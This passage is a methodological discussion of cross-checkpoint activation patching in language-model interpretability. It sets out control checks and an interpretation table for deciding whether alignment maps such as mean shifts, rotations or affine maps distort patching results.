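The task matrix closed 83% of the gap between the probe and the fine-tuned model on HANS, but only 22% on emotions. A high figure is a success when the goal is to adapt a model with little compute, but a reason for caution when a linear map is used to align two checkpoints before a patch. The map could turn base-model activations into something close to fine-tuned ones, and the patch would then seem to show that the base model already had the ability.

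The text used for fitting therefore matters as much as the type of map. In the earlier two-token example, a reflection fitted on the two statements corrects the reversed coordinate whether the model has changed its convention or has learned to call true statements false. Fitting on unrelated text can help distinguish these cases, because a changed convention should reverse the coordinate there too, while a habit learned for one kind of question should not. The coordinate must vary in the unrelated text, or the fit can't determine its sign.

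### Checks before trusting a patch

The following procedure is a synthesis of controls from these studies, and no published study has tested it as a whole.

1. Patch each model into itself. The output should not change at all, as Zhou confirmed for the four-way test. Then insert each kind of map that the study will use, fitted from the model to itself. Any change in the output now comes from the fitting, for example from too few tokens or too large a penalty.

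2. Patch between the two checkpoints on a task that fine-tuning left alone, without a map. Choose questions on which both give the same answers with similar confidence, and make them about as difficult as those in the main experiment, which Laubrock's factual statements were not. Also patch in activations from a prompt with a different answer, to make sure that the recipient uses what it receives. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, compares such clean and corrupted donors directly, and scores each patch on the same scale as in patching within one model, where 0 matches the recipient's own corrupted run and 1 its clean run.

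3. Fit a mean shift and a Procrustes map on neutral text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning or the test questions. Use several times as many tokens as the stream has dimensions, leave out the first token of each text, and measure the error on further text. If a rotation hardly reduces that error, there is little reason to use it.

4. Repeat the patches with each map, on both the unaffected task and the one under study, and compare the effects with those of the direct patches. An affine map or a trained layer is best kept as a last resort and compared with self-stitching.

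| Unaffected task | Task under study | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct patch works | Maps hardly change the effect | The checkpoints share coordinates, so no map is needed |
| Direct patch fails, rotation repairs it | Rotation changes the effect | The coordinates have changed, so the rotated patch is the better measure |
| Direct patch works | The effect is weak with or without a rotation | The donor's activations lack something, or the behaviour depends on other layers |
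| Direct patch works | Only an affine map or trained layer produces the effect | The map may have supplied the ability itself |
| Direct patch fails, rotation doesn't help | Results are hard to interpret | The mismatch is local or not a rotation, or one checkpoint is damaged |

In the third case, the natural next step is to try Zhou's four combinations. Zhou recommends reporting $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ and $C$ together, because we can't tell from the late layers' effect in their own model whether they also work on the base model's activations. If the mean shift alone removes an effect, it is best to report both the direct and the shifted patch, because a constant offset may be part of what the model learned from narrow fine-tuning.
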